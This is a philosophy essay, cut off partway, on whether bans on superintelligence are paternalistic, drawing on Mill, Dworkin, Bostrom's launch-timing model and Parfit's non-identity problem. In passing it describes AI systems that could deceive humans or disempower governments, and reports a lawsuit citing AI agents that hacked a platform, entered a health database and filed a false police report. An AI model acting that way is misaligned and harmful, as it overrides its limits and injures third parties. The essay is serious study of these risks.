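# Collective Paternalism: Restricting Whole Societies for Their Own Protection

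## What paternalism is and how it applies to a whole society

Paternalism is interfering with people without their consent on the grounds that it is good for them. The standard example is a law that makes motorcyclists wear helmets. Another is a doctor who hides a grim diagnosis to spare the patient. Philosophers mostly discuss paternalism toward individuals, but collective paternalism targets a whole group, whether a population, a people or, at the limit, humanity. This last case is no longer hypothetical, because legislators in two countries have proposed to forbid anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all domains. They want to protect everyone by closing off a technology that some people want very much. The complaint that this is paternalistic is hard to assess, partly because it depends on exactly what the proposals would forbid.

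### The proposed bans

In September 2026 Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. It would permanently prohibit any person or company from developing or deploying superintelligence. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, give the word two alternative meanings. It covers a system that shows, or that someone could easily modify to show, capabilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. It also covers a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which includes overthrowing or undermining the US government. A machine that merely equalled people at many tasks would meet the "match or exceed" test, so the sponsors' definition is a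 good deal wider than the usual one. (The summary predates the bill's introduction. An Associated Press report, Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), gives the threshold as exceeding human ability.)

The prohibition also covers systems well short of superintelligence. Del Schlangen, in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), quotes the bill's clause on "precursor" characteristics, meaning any that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six and bans developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays any of them. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Others, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), are the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify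 the system's own functions. Schlangen objects that the sponsors themselves describe today's models as able to automate research and hack into computers, so the ban would cover AI that people already use. That seems right, given the quoted wording. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, which can also be true because most software would be unaffected while the leading companies' best models became illegal.

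Besides the ban, the proposal would pause development of the most advanced AI until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had set safety rules and a process for reviewing models. A pause, unlike a ban, has a built-in end, either a date or a condition. Once the pause ended, companies would have to submit plans before development and get the department's approval before releasing a system to the public. People who break the prohibitions could go to prison for up to 20 years, a maximum that Sanders and Casar compare to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

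Congress has not passed the bill, and the Associated Press considered it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. President Trump opposes what he calls a "globalist scheme to control" AI and describes superintelligence as a race to win. The bill lapses if it is still pending when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Casar said in November that he wants a "skinny bill" in the next Congress, aimed only at recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI.

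The British counterpart, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, uses a narrower definition. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it on 8 September 2026, and ControlAI, a campaign group that warns of human extinction from AI, drafted it. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains that the bill targets AI that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can neutralise, displace or get around the human authorities. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft that circulated before the introduction, defines those authorities as the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The draft sets a maximum sentence of life imprisonment for individuals and a maximum fine for companies of £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. It would also require ministers to seek an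 international prohibition. More than 70 MPs and peers signed a letter in support (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*), but the government declined to back the bill, and bills from individual members rarely become law without that backing. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government did not rule out narrower measures on national security.

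Both bills came after the Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter with no legal force that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published in October 2025. Its signatories, who include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. Although they use the word "prohibition", they are asking for a pause. They would require public consent to lift the restriction but not to impose it. This asymmetry is odd if the worry is paternalism, but it makes sense if the worry is that companies are exposing the public to a danger it never accepted.

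### The three components

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin's 1971 essay *Paternalism* defines the term, roughly, as interference with a person's liberty of action for reasons that refer "exclusively" to the welfare, good, happiness, needs, interests or values of the person coerced. His examples are mostly laws, such as helmet rules, bans on swimming when no lifeguard is on duty, compulsory saving for retirement and limits on gambling. His later entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, also titled *Paternalism*, refines the definition. On this account, X acts paternalistically towards Y by doing or omitting something when three conditions hold: the act or omission interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy, X does it without Y's consent, and X does it only because X believes it will improve Y's welfare (which includes preventing its decline) or otherwise promote Y's interests, values or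 good.

The later definition is broader in two ways. First, it adds autonomy to liberty, which brings in deception. A physician who tells a widow that her husband died instantly, when he died horribly, has coerced nobody but may still have treated her paternalistically. Second, it replaces "against her will" with "without consent", which also covers a person who has neither agreed nor objected because she doesn't know what others are doing on her behalf. The second change matters for whole populations because most people have never formed a view on whether anyone should build superintelligence, and under the later definition their silence does not count as agreement.

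The benevolent reason causes the most trouble, because legislatures seldom act for only one reason. Dworkin's example is a helmet law that the Rhode Island Supreme Court upheld on the ground that injured riders might end up needing public support. He thought this reasoning very dubious, but if it is sound, a law that started as paternalism can be justified as protecting taxpayers without any change to its wording. A critic who calls a law paternalistic is therefore objecting to a reason for it, and has to show that the law rests on that reason.

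Dworkin himself questions whether the good of the people restricted must be the only reason for a restriction to count as paternalistic, and suggests choosing whichever analysis is most useful for the problem at hand. The strict reading is not much use for a population, because almost any ban protects somebody besides the people it restricts, so almost no ban would count. Under a more useful test, applied to each group separately, a ban is paternalistic towards certain people to the extent that the case for overriding their choice rests on their own good. One law can then be paternalistic towards some of the people under it and not towards others.

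By this test, most of the stated reasons for the AI bills are not paternalistic. In a press release from his office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sen. Bernie Sanders argues that AI companies are losing control of their technology and that a handful of "Big Tech oligarchs" should not decide humanity's future. Casar cites Americans' security, freedom and lives. Sobel told Parliament that a country which allows such a threat to arise within its borders is not truly sovereign. None of them argues that AI developers would lead better lives if someone stopped them. These are arguments for protecting the public from a few companies. They leave open how to treat members of the public who would rather take the risk, and the charge of paternalism has force, if at all, in their case.

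### The harm principle

The benchmark for judging paternalism is a principle John Stuart Mill set out in *On Liberty* (1859): power may be used over people against their will only to prevent harm to others, not for their own physical or moral good. Dworkin points out that Mill's "one very simple principle" contains two claims, that preventing harm to others can justify compulsion and that the good of the person compelled never can. Hardly anyone disputes the first claim, and arguments about paternalism are about the second.

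Mill meant the principle to apply to adults of sound mind. He excepted children and others who still need care, because they cannot yet or can no longer judge for themselves. He also excepted what he called backward societies, which in practice meant colonised peoples. Dworkin thinks the exception for children suggests what could justify paternalism in general. A parent who restricts a child is in effect betting that the child will later see the point of the restriction.

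Dworkin finds two arguments behind Mill's principle, and they don't hold up equally well when applied to AI. One is about consequences. People know their own feelings and circumstances far better than officials do, and care more about them, so interference usually goes wrong. Dworkin thinks this supports only a presumption against paternalism, since people sometimes judge their own interests poorly and Mill admitted large exceptions in other contexts. The presumption looks even weaker for superintelligence, because knowing better than any senator how she wants to live gives an ordinary citizen no special insight into whether a machine will stay under control.

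The other line of argument is about the value of choosing. It holds that a way of life is best for a person because it is "his own mode", whatever its other merits, and that coercing him for his own good denies his standing as an independent agent. This argument does not depend on anyone being well informed, so the obscurity of the technology does not weaken it. But Mill confined it to self-regarding conduct, which affects only the person who chooses it, or affects others only with their free and informed consent.

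### Kinds of paternalism

Writers on the subject sort paternalism along several lines, and the labels are easy to confuse.

Soft and hard paternalists disagree about whether anyone may ever override an informed and voluntary choice. A soft paternalist thinks benevolent interference is justified only when the choice is not informed and voluntary, or to find out whether it is (Mill's example was a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge). A soft paternalist can accept a pharmacist withholding strong sleeping pills until she has checked that the customer understands the dose. If he does understand and she still refuses because he would be better off without the pills, only a hard paternalist can defend her. Some people also use "soft paternalism" for nudges, such as putting the fruit at eye level in a cafeteria. Unlike bans, nudges leave every option open.

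A weak paternalist corrects people's poor choice of means but leaves their ends alone, while a strong paternalist will also override ends he thinks are mistaken. For example, if a driver cares more about safety than convenience but never fastens her seat belt, a weak paternalist would make her buckle up because she is defeating her own purpose. A strong paternalist would also compel a driver who has thought about it and prefers the freedom of not wearing one, because he thinks that preference is itself a mistake.

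A single law can impose different kinds of paternalism on different people. Suppose superintelligence would be very likely to kill people, and a law bans it. One person opposes the ban because she thinks the danger is science fiction. She wants to live to ninety but has the facts wrong, so stopping her for her own good requires only weak paternalism, and perhaps only soft paternalism. Another person opposes the ban because he has a fatal illness. He accepts that the risk is this high but judges that a small chance of a cure is worth it. He has made no factual mistake, so stopping him for his own good requires paternalism that is both strong and hard.

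The last distinction is between pure and impure paternalism. Pure paternalism restricts only the people it protects, as seat belt laws do. Impure paternalism also restricts others. For example, a ban on selling a dangerous drug restricts the seller in order to protect the buyer. Dworkin argues that this is more than ordinary protection from harm by others, such as a rule against factory pollution, because the drug harms buyers only with their active cooperation. They can avoid the harm by not buying, while the factory's neighbours have no such way to avoid the pollution.

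It matters whether an AI developer is more like the drug seller or the factory. A company whose chatbot gives its own users bad advice is close to the drug seller. A company building a system that could overpower a government is close to the factory, since the results would reach people who never used the product. The British definition fits the factory case, because it applies only to systems that can do serious damage to national security. So does the half of the American definition that concerns the disempowerment of humanity. The other half is harder to classify, because it would ban a system that matched human performance at many tasks even if the system threatened nobody. Supporters have to defend that part of the ban as a precaution, on the ground that such systems lead to dangerous ones.

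### From a patient to a population

When a patient refuses an operation, her doctor can ask what she is afraid of, tell her the odds, check that she has understood, and then accept her refusal. This works because the doctor is dealing with one person, who bears most of the consequences whether or not she has the operation. A legislature is dealing with many people, and the consequences of acting or not acting are spread among them.

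Members of a population stand to lose different things. A healthy twenty-year-old has more years at stake in a catastrophe than someone who is dying, and the dying person may have more to gain from faster medical research. They also want different things, and some would accept a real chance of disaster for the sake of abundance or discovery that others care little about. They differ in what they know as well, though knowledge does not produce agreement. Several current employees of leading AI companies have endorsed the Sanders and Casar bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games." These employees are among the people the law would bind most directly, so some of its targets, though not all, have consented to it in advance.

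Mill wrote that when society overrules a person in his own affairs, it has to rely on general presumptions. These may be entirely wrong and, even when right, are as likely as not to be misapplied to individual cases. Lawmakers cannot adjust a presumption for each of the millions of people a statute covers, the way a doctor can drop one after meeting a patient.

A state worried about paternalism towards motorcyclists could exempt any adult who signed a waiver and carried enough insurance, but individuals cannot opt out of a danger or a ban that covers a whole society. If one company builds an uncontrollable system, it exposes even people who would have refused the risk, while a ban that holds also binds people who would have accepted it. Letting each person decide is therefore not an option, and how to treat a group that divides on the question is a separate problem. A principled objection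 to paternalism does not by itself settle the matter in favour of permission, because people who never agreed to the danger also have a complaint, and the harm principle was written to address complaints like theirs.

A ban on superintelligence seems to interfere with the public as well as with the very few people who could build one, because the state would be stepping between willing suppliers and willing customers. Drug laws do the same, and they are a standard example of paternalism towards users. A defender of a ban could reply that nobody has a right to have a company build superintelligence for them, and could compare the public to a child in an example of Dworkin's. A father doubts that one of his children can handle money, so he leaves that child's share to a sibling, to spend in the child's interest. The child had no legal claim to the money, and Dworkin sees no interference with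 liberty there, nor, on most conceptions, with autonomy. But a person who wants to buy a forbidden drug has no right to have anyone manufacture it either. The interference would be severe under ControlAI's draft, which provides that someone accused of intentionally developing superintelligence cannot plead in defence that the work was meant to produce "benefits of any kind". People who hoped for those benefits would lose something, even if they would never have worked on the system themselves.

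Whether an AI ban is paternalistic, and towards whom, then depends on whether the risk falls only on people who have chosen it or also on third parties who have not. It also depends on who has agreed to the restriction, who has agreed to the danger, and how well those who want to go ahead understand what they would be accepting, given that the developers themselves do not fully understand it. Finally, it depends on whether the state, when it overrules people who would knowingly take the gamble, is acting for their sake or for everybody else's.

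## Whether a risk to everyone alive counts as self-regarding

Mill, in *On Liberty*, leaves a person free in conduct that affects only himself, or that affects others "only with their free, voluntary, and undeceived consent and participation". He uses "only himself" to mean "directly, and in the first instance", because whatever affects a person may affect others through him. On this test, a man's drinking can still be self-regarding even if it kills him and leaves his family grieving.

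Mill himself raises the objection that nobody lives in isolation, and that people who ruin themselves nearly always damage somebody else. He concedes this, and holds that a case leaves "the province of liberty" once it involves definite damage, or a definite risk of it, to an individual or the public. A man who drinks away the money he owes his creditors has broken a "distinct and assignable obligation", and society may punish him for the breach, though not for the drinking. It may also punish a policeman for being drunk on duty. But Mill says that, for the sake of freedom, society has to put up with "merely contingent" injury, which comes from conduct that breaches no specific duty to the public and hurts no identifiable person except the person acting.

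Raphael Cohen-Almagor, in *Between Autonomy and State Regulation*, wonders whether distinguishing self-regarding from other-regarding conduct is worth the effort, since purely self-regarding conduct is almost impossible to find. That is a serious problem for drink or gambling, where people can harm others by ruining themselves. It matters much less for superintelligence, because a system that escaped control would harm other people directly, and just as badly if the developer were unhurt.

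### A few developers and everybody else

If we consider people individually, the risk is one that some people impose on others. A small number of people at a handful of companies are building something that could kill billions of others, most of whom have never agreed to it. The developers would die too, but that doesn't make the risk self-regarding, just as a drunk driver's risk to himself doesn't make drunk driving his private affair.

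Opponents of the companies describe the danger this way in court. On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that they want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026) alleges "catastrophic risks to the public" from systems that the companies do not fully understand and cannot reliably control. It lists incidents in which AI agents hacked another company's platform, got into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. The victims were third parties who had not chosen the risk they bore.

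In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, a separate suit against OpenAI, California Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses the company of having "misled and endangered the public and users of its services". Users differ from the public under Mill's test because they have at least chosen to deal with the company. But if OpenAI misled them, they did not give the undeceived consent that the test requires.

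The difficult word in Mill's formula is "definite". Unlike the break-ins, extinction is only a forecast, and a company could call it a contingent injury of the kind a free society should tolerate. The plaintiffs answer by citing one of the companies' own chief executives, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at about 25%. Mill gives no figure for how likely a harm must be to count as a definite risk. But he was asking society to bear an "inconvenience" that hurts nobody in particular, and if Amodei's estimate is anywhere near right, the risk from AI is much more serious than that.

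The danger to others gives lawmakers a non-paternalistic reason for a ban, but they still have to show that the ban would do more good than harm. In a passage that Cohen-Almagor quotes, Mill holds that once conduct damages other people's interests, society has jurisdiction over it, and whether interfering would promote the general welfare becomes "open to discussion".

### Humanity gambling with itself

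The same facts support a collective description, in which humanity both takes the risk and bears it, since everyone alive is at risk. On this description, humanity building superintelligence is like a climber attempting a dangerous peak, and stopping humanity for its own good would be paternalism.

A risk isn't self-regarding just because everyone is exposed to it. Mill's test is whether each exposed person, other than the agent, has consented. The size of the group matters only because unanimous consent becomes less likely as the group grows. Poisoning a reservoir that a whole town drinks from isn't self-regarding, even though everyone in the town, including the poisoner, is exposed.

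The collective description works only if humanity is an agent that makes choices, and not just a name for all the people there are. Mill distrusted this way of talking. He described self-government as the government "of each by all the rest", since the people who exercise power are not always the people subject to it. And if humanity is a single agent, a worldwide ban it adopted would also be its own decision, with no outsider to interfere. An objector who calls the ban paternalistic therefore has to be inconsistent, treating humanity as one person when it takes the risk and as many people when some of them forbid it.

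### Punchers and brawlers

People can endanger one another without forming a collective agent. The philosopher Kalle Grill (2018) considers such cases in *Paternalism by and towards Groups*. Suppose A is trying to hit B, B is trying to hit C, and C is trying to hit A. A bystander who keeps all three apart interferes with each of them and leaves each better off, and all three may object. Grill argues that this is still not paternalistic, because A benefits only from the restraint on C, not from the restraint on A.

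Suppose two supporters of rival sports clubs are both keen to fight for their teams. Separating them for their own good is paternalistic towards both, because each wants the fight and has invited the other to hit him. One could again say that a bystander who separates them stops each for the sake of the other, but Grill finds that less plausible here because the men share the same aim and take pride partly in the risk of getting hurt.

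Grill distinguishes people who want a risk, either for its own sake or as an integral part of what they are after, from people who merely accept it to get something else. The number of people doesn't affect this distinction. Two people who each want to see the other punched, and accept being punched in return, are punchers too. Grill makes an exception for people who are committed to fighting their own battles. They want to be unprotected, so protecting them is paternalistic even when the threat comes from an attacker. It follows that a law against harming others that everybody opposed would be paternalistic if they wanted to go unprotected themselves, but not if they wanted other people to be unprotected.

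AI companies in a race resemble punchers. Each wants to build its own system and tolerates the danger from its rivals, so a law that stops all of them protects each mainly from the others. The comparison is imperfect because a company's own system also endangers the people who build it. If five companies were equally dangerous, about a fifth of a developer's protection from a ban would come from the restriction on his own company. Grill also suspects that his distinction applies only where the other party intentionally causes the harm or risk, and the companies do not intend a catastrophe, even if they knowingly risk one.

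A person who is ill and hopes that superintelligence will find a cure is harder to classify. She doesn't want the danger but accepts it for the sake of something else. Taken literally, Grill's distinction makes her a puncher, so a ban would interfere only with the developers. Yet a drug user also accepts the damage for the sake of the high, and Grill counts a ban on sales as interference with the buyer. It may be better to ask whether someone could get what they want without the risk. A puncher could, if his own attacker missed. The patient can't, because the launch that might lead to her cure is also what might kill her. On this test she belongs with the brawlers, and stopping the launch for her sake would be paternalistic towards her, though stopping it for the sake of a neighbour who never agreed to the risk would not.

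### If every adult agreed

If every living adult freely agreed to a launch, understanding the danger, the launch would pass Mill's test with respect to them. Stopping them for their own good would be paternalistic, though it is hard to see who could do so if every adult had agreed.

More than two billion children would still be exposed. Mill extends the freedom to join with others in a common purpose only to people "of full age, and not forced or deceived", and his exception for children covers protecting them from others as well as from themselves. So even in the most favourable case, a risk to everyone alive is not wholly self-regarding. Adults who are too ill or disabled to decide raise the same problem, and people not yet born may do so too. A defender of the launch could reply that adults expose children to danger all the time, for example by driving them to school. This shows that exposing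 children to a risk can be acceptable, but not that the children chose it.

Parents consent to surgery, among other things, on their children's behalf, but they do so as trustees, and the operation has to be good for the child. Mill did not regard children as an extension of their parents. He favoured compulsory education, which, as Cohen-Almagor points out, limits parents' freedom to choose their children's schooling. Whether parents could accept the gamble for their children therefore depends on whether it is a good gamble for the children.

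### The prudential case for taking the risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has warned about human extinction for more than two decades, has made the most developed case that building superintelligence is a good gamble for nearly everybody. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. He rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette because about 170,000 people already die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and on present trends everyone now alive will die too. He counts only the interests of people alive today, which is a narrow form of the person-affecting view, on which an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist.

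His simplest model compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). With it, he assumes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy person in their early twenties, about 0.07% a year. If the yearly risk stays constant at m, the average remaining life is 1/m, which here comes to about 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if

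(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means x < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If success added only 20 years, so that people could expect 60, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the limit would fall to about 33%.

The general formula also allows for a change in the quality of life. Write m₀ and m₁ for the yearly risk of death before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ for how good a year of life is before and after. Life without superintelligence is worth q₀/m₀, and a launch is worth (1 − x) × q₁/m₁. Launching is therefore better if

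x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀)

The 97% figure depends heavily on giving a year of life in the distant future the same weight as next year. Bostrom's later models discount future years, at 3% annually in his medium case. Mathematically this works like an extra yearly risk of death, so the 40 years shrink to 1/(0.025 + 0.03), or about 18, while the 1,400 shrink to about 33. He also allows for risk aversion, since few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it. In his medium case doubling a life makes it only about 1.7 times as valuable. He uses these refinements to work out when to launch, but they can equally be applied to the choice between now and never:

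| Assumptions about life after success | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97% |
| 1,400 years, discounted at 3% | 44% |
| 1,400 years, discounted at 3%, twice as good | 72% |
| The same, with medium risk aversion | 61% |
| 60 years | 33% |
| 60 years, twice as good | 67% |

All of these figures are very high by the standards of any other technology, but they differ too much for the argument to rely on the 97%.

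Waiting changes the problem, because safety research can reduce the risk while people go on dying of other things. If the risk of catastrophe starts at p₀ and declines at a continuous rate r, the best time to wait (ignoring discounting and quality of life) is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if the result is negative. The formula weighs the yearly fall in the risk against the chance of dying that year and missing a launch that would have gone well. Take a risk of 50% that shrinks by a tenth each year. The best wait is a little over nine years, by which time the risk is about 19%. Discounting at 3% lengthens the wait to about eleven years, because the distant centuries at stake count for less while the danger of dying soon keeps nearly its full weight. Risk aversion also lengthens waits, and a better life after success shortens them. If that life would be good enough, discounting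 has the opposite effect, since impatient people want it sooner.

Very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch, because fast progress soon makes the danger small and slow progress means that waiting gains little. A long wait makes sense only if the initial risk is very high and progress is moderate. If the risk is extreme and hardly falling, the best choice is never to launch. Bostrom expects progress to be fastest once researchers have the finished system to study, so he leans towards reaching that point quickly and then pausing, often for months or a few years, before full deployment.

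### One patient or eight billion

The heart patient has one prognosis. Humanity has billions, and Bostrom acknowledges that they conflict. Other things equal, people who are old or sick should prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and healthy, and people whose lives are miserable should prefer an earlier one than people whose lives are comfortable. His formula gives an idea of the gap. With a risk that again starts at 50% and shrinks by a tenth each year, someone with eight years left does best if the launch is immediate, while someone with sixty years left does best if it comes almost thirteen years later. (This treats each person's yearly risk of death as constant, which if anything understates how safely a healthy twenty-year-old can wait.)

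An immediate launch would suit the older person by exposing the younger one to an even chance of death that she has good reason to put off. A surgical patient risks only his own years, but here some people would be risking other people's. One way to settle this conflict is to add up everyone's expected years and choose the launch date with the highest total. Calling that prudence hides the moral judgement it involves about how to trade one person's life against another's. Bostrom himself goes on to argue that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, since they have less to lose and less time to wait. That argument is about fairness between people, and it would make no sense if humanity were a single self.

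Bostrom's model also undermines the idea that parents could consent for their children, because a child's best date usually comes later than the parents'. Parents who agreed to their own best date would be putting the child at risk to gain years for themselves. To act as trustees, they would have to insist on the child's date. Bostrom notes that grandparents may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake and younger people may want to hurry for their parents' sake, and he thinks the two effects might roughly cancel. Even if they do, a ten-year-old can't consent to the risk of an earlier date for her grandmother's sake.

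### Whose decision it is

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström's main complaint about the paper is that Bostrom "says not a word about consent". The surgery analogy is open to this objection because a competent patient decides for herself whether to have an operation, and a surgeon may not operate against her will just because he has calculated that she would gain.

Häggström also doubts that most people want what the model assumes. He guesses that most would find it absurd to accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. An advocate of launching superintelligence could answer that these people are confused about their real interests. Häggström calls this "a kind of paternalism", and he is right, at least if the advocate acts on it. People who launched superintelligence over the public's objections, in order to save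 the public from ageing, would be overriding others for those others' own good. A company that launched it for profit would not be acting paternalistically, but the launch would be just as dangerous.

Requiring literally everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a blanket prohibition, which even Häggström considers a bit much. He asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. (Whether a majority can consent for everyone else is a separate problem.)

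Other critics dispute the calculation. The simple model gives a failed launch a value of zero, which treats death as the worst possible outcome, but a badly controlled superintelligence might also leave people alive in permanent servitude or suffering. If a failure were as bad as 1,400 good years are good, the condition would become (1 − x) × 1,400 − x × 1,400 > 40, and the limit on x would drop from 97% to about 49%. The model also leaves out people's wish to live in a world they understand and their wish for the world to carry on after them.

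Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He points out that nobody fully controls the timing and that a pause could go wrong in many ways. Häggström regards such disclaimers as a prepared fallback that lets Bostrom defend a modest calculation when challenged, while readers absorb a bolder message. That seems a little harsh, since working out what follows from one moral assumption is ordinary philosophy. But the paper ends with a slogan, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", that policymakers could easily take as advice. A calculation of life expectancy also cannot settle who is entitled to take the risk. Häggström also objects to counting only people alive today. He cares about later generations, and the model gives no weight to them or to his concern for them.

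## Whether future generations count as third parties

Suppose that every living person, including every child, somehow understood the risk of extinction and agreed to take it. Nobody alive would then be a third party, and the harm principle would permit a ban only if it also protects people who are not yet born. (In the real world plenty of living people object, so a ban does not have to rest on the unborn.)

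The choice affects future generations in different ways. Some people will exist whatever anyone decides. Others will exist in conditions that the choice determines, such as a world in which humans have permanently lost control. And if humanity dies out, a great many people who might have lived never will. The harm principle is much easier to apply to people who will exist than to those who never will.

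### People who will exist in any case

The simplest view of harm, which the philosopher Neil Sinclair (2013) discusses in connection with climate change, is that you harm someone by leaving them worse off than they were before you acted. This can't be right for future generations, who did not exist before you acted. The obvious fix is to ask whether they are worse off than they would otherwise have been.

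The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *The Non-Identity Problem*, imagines leaving broken glass in the undergrowth of a wood. A hundred years later it cuts a child, who would otherwise have walked through unhurt. Parfit has harmed her even though she did not exist when he left the glass. He compares distance in time to distance in space. If he shoots an arrow into a far-off wood and it hits somebody, the victim's distance is no excuse.

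Parfit's *Energy Policy and the Further Future* gives a case closer to AI. A lazy technician doesn't check a tank of buried nuclear waste, and two centuries later it leaks, killing and injuring thousands. Skipping the check changed nobody's life in the meantime, so the same people would have been born either way. An AI company would be in the technician's position if it skipped a safety test on a system already in use and the flaw stayed hidden for decades. The people the flaw eventually hurt would have existed anyway, and would have been better off if the company had run the test. They are third parties in the full sense, even if their grandparents consented to the risk.

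### The non-identity problem

Unlike a skipped test, a decision to launch or ban superintelligence would immediately start to change people's lives, and therefore who is born. Parfit claims that if your parents had not conceived you within a month of when they did, you would never have existed, and any child they had instead would have been somebody else. Any large policy changes whom people marry and when they conceive. In 1974 a miners' strike made British television close down an hour early, which according to Parfit affected the timing of thousands of conceptions. He also suggests that few people would have been born if nobody had invented railways. The effects of choosing one policy over another spread until, after a century or two, nobody alive under one would have been born under the other.

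Superintelligence would presumably change who is born at least as much as railways did. Suppose its launch leaves humans alive and comfortable but with no say in how machines run the world, and a woman born in 2250 resents this. If her ancestors had banned the technology, she would not have existed, so the launch has not made her worse off as long as her life is worth living. This is the non-identity problem, in which a choice can produce a much worse future without being worse for anyone who lives in it.

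Parfit thinks such a choice is still open to objection, perhaps as much as if it had made people worse off. He compares two medical programmes, of which a government can afford only one. The first would test pregnant women for a condition that disables the child they are carrying, and treat it. The second would test women who are planning a pregnancy, and tell those with a different condition to wait two months until it passes. Each would result in 1,000 fewer disabled children a year. Cancelling the first programme would make particular children worse off, but cancelling the second would make nobody worse off, because women who waited would have had different children. Parfit is inclined to judge the programmes equally worthwhile.

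If he is right, there is a strong moral reason to avoid a future under machine control, but it does not follow that Mill's principle covers it. Courts have faced the same difficulty in "wrongful life" cases, in which a child with a serious genetic disorder sues medical professionals for failing to warn the parents before conception or for misusing tests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, most courts have felt forced to reject these claims, because the child would not have existed without the negligence and so cannot show that it left her worse off. A legislature that understood harm in the same way would have to conclude that nobody had harmed the woman of 2250.

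Some philosophers think this understanding of harm is too narrow. Elizabeth Harman's *Can We Harm and Benefit in Creating?* (2004) argues that non-identity cases do involve harm and that the harm explains why the actions are wrong. An example from Parfit shows the appeal of this view. A drunk driver hits you and you lose a leg. A year later war breaks out, and if you had not been injured, the army would have conscripted you and you would have died. The driver is still to blame, even though the injury saved your life. Parfit thinks the example proves little, because the driver could not have foreseen the benefit, but a government that understands the non-identity problem knows in advance that its policy will not be worse for the people it affects.

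*Have We Solved the Non-Identity Problem?* argues that polluters do harm future people, but that the reason not to pollute is weaker than it seems, because harm that leaves its victim no worse off can be justifiable as a necessary side effect of benefiting others. AI developers could similarly say that the woman's lack of freedom was an unavoidable side effect of curing people who were alive in 2030.

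I'd be less ready to accept that excuse for loss of control than for a lower standard of living.

The woman herself might answer this way, and an example from the philosopher Gregory Kavka supports her. A couple sign a contract to conceive a child and hand it over at birth as a slave in return for $50,000. The child's life is worth living, and the child would never have existed without the contract, yet what the couple do is outrageous.

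Parfit (2017), in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, doubts that appeals to rights or respect can solve the general problem. He compares two women. Any child Sarah has will die at forty. Clare's child will too if she conceives now, but if she waits two months she will have a different child who lives to eighty. Sarah does no wrong by having a child. By conceiving now, Clare would treat her child exactly as Sarah treats hers, so if Clare acts wrongly, it cannot be because of how she treats her child. This argument is convincing about short lives but less so about slavery. A couple who could only ever have a child by selling it into slavery would still seem to wrong that child. People born under permanent machine rule therefore have a plausible complaint, even if they would not have existed without the launch.

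### The asymmetry about creating lives

If life after a launch were not worth living, nearly everyone would agree that its victims had a complaint. Most people also think it is wrong to have a child who is certain to be miserable, but not wrong to decline to have one who would be happy. Pummer calls this pair of beliefs the Procreation Asymmetry in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*.

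The philosopher Jan Narveson gave it an influential defence in *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (1967). He held that duties always concern particular people and have the form "for each person, do not make that person suffer", so someone can break such a duty only if a person suffers. Parents who knowingly have a miserable child break it, because the child suffers. A couple who have no child have not made anybody less happy than he might have been, because the child does not exist.

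Narveson uses an imaginary country called Fervia to illustrate the mistake he sees in the opposite view. Its king promises a sharp rise in the Fervians' general happiness, then annexes a city of blissful Martians. The average goes up, but none of the original Fervians is any happier. Narveson thinks that having a happy child in order to increase happiness makes the same mistake.

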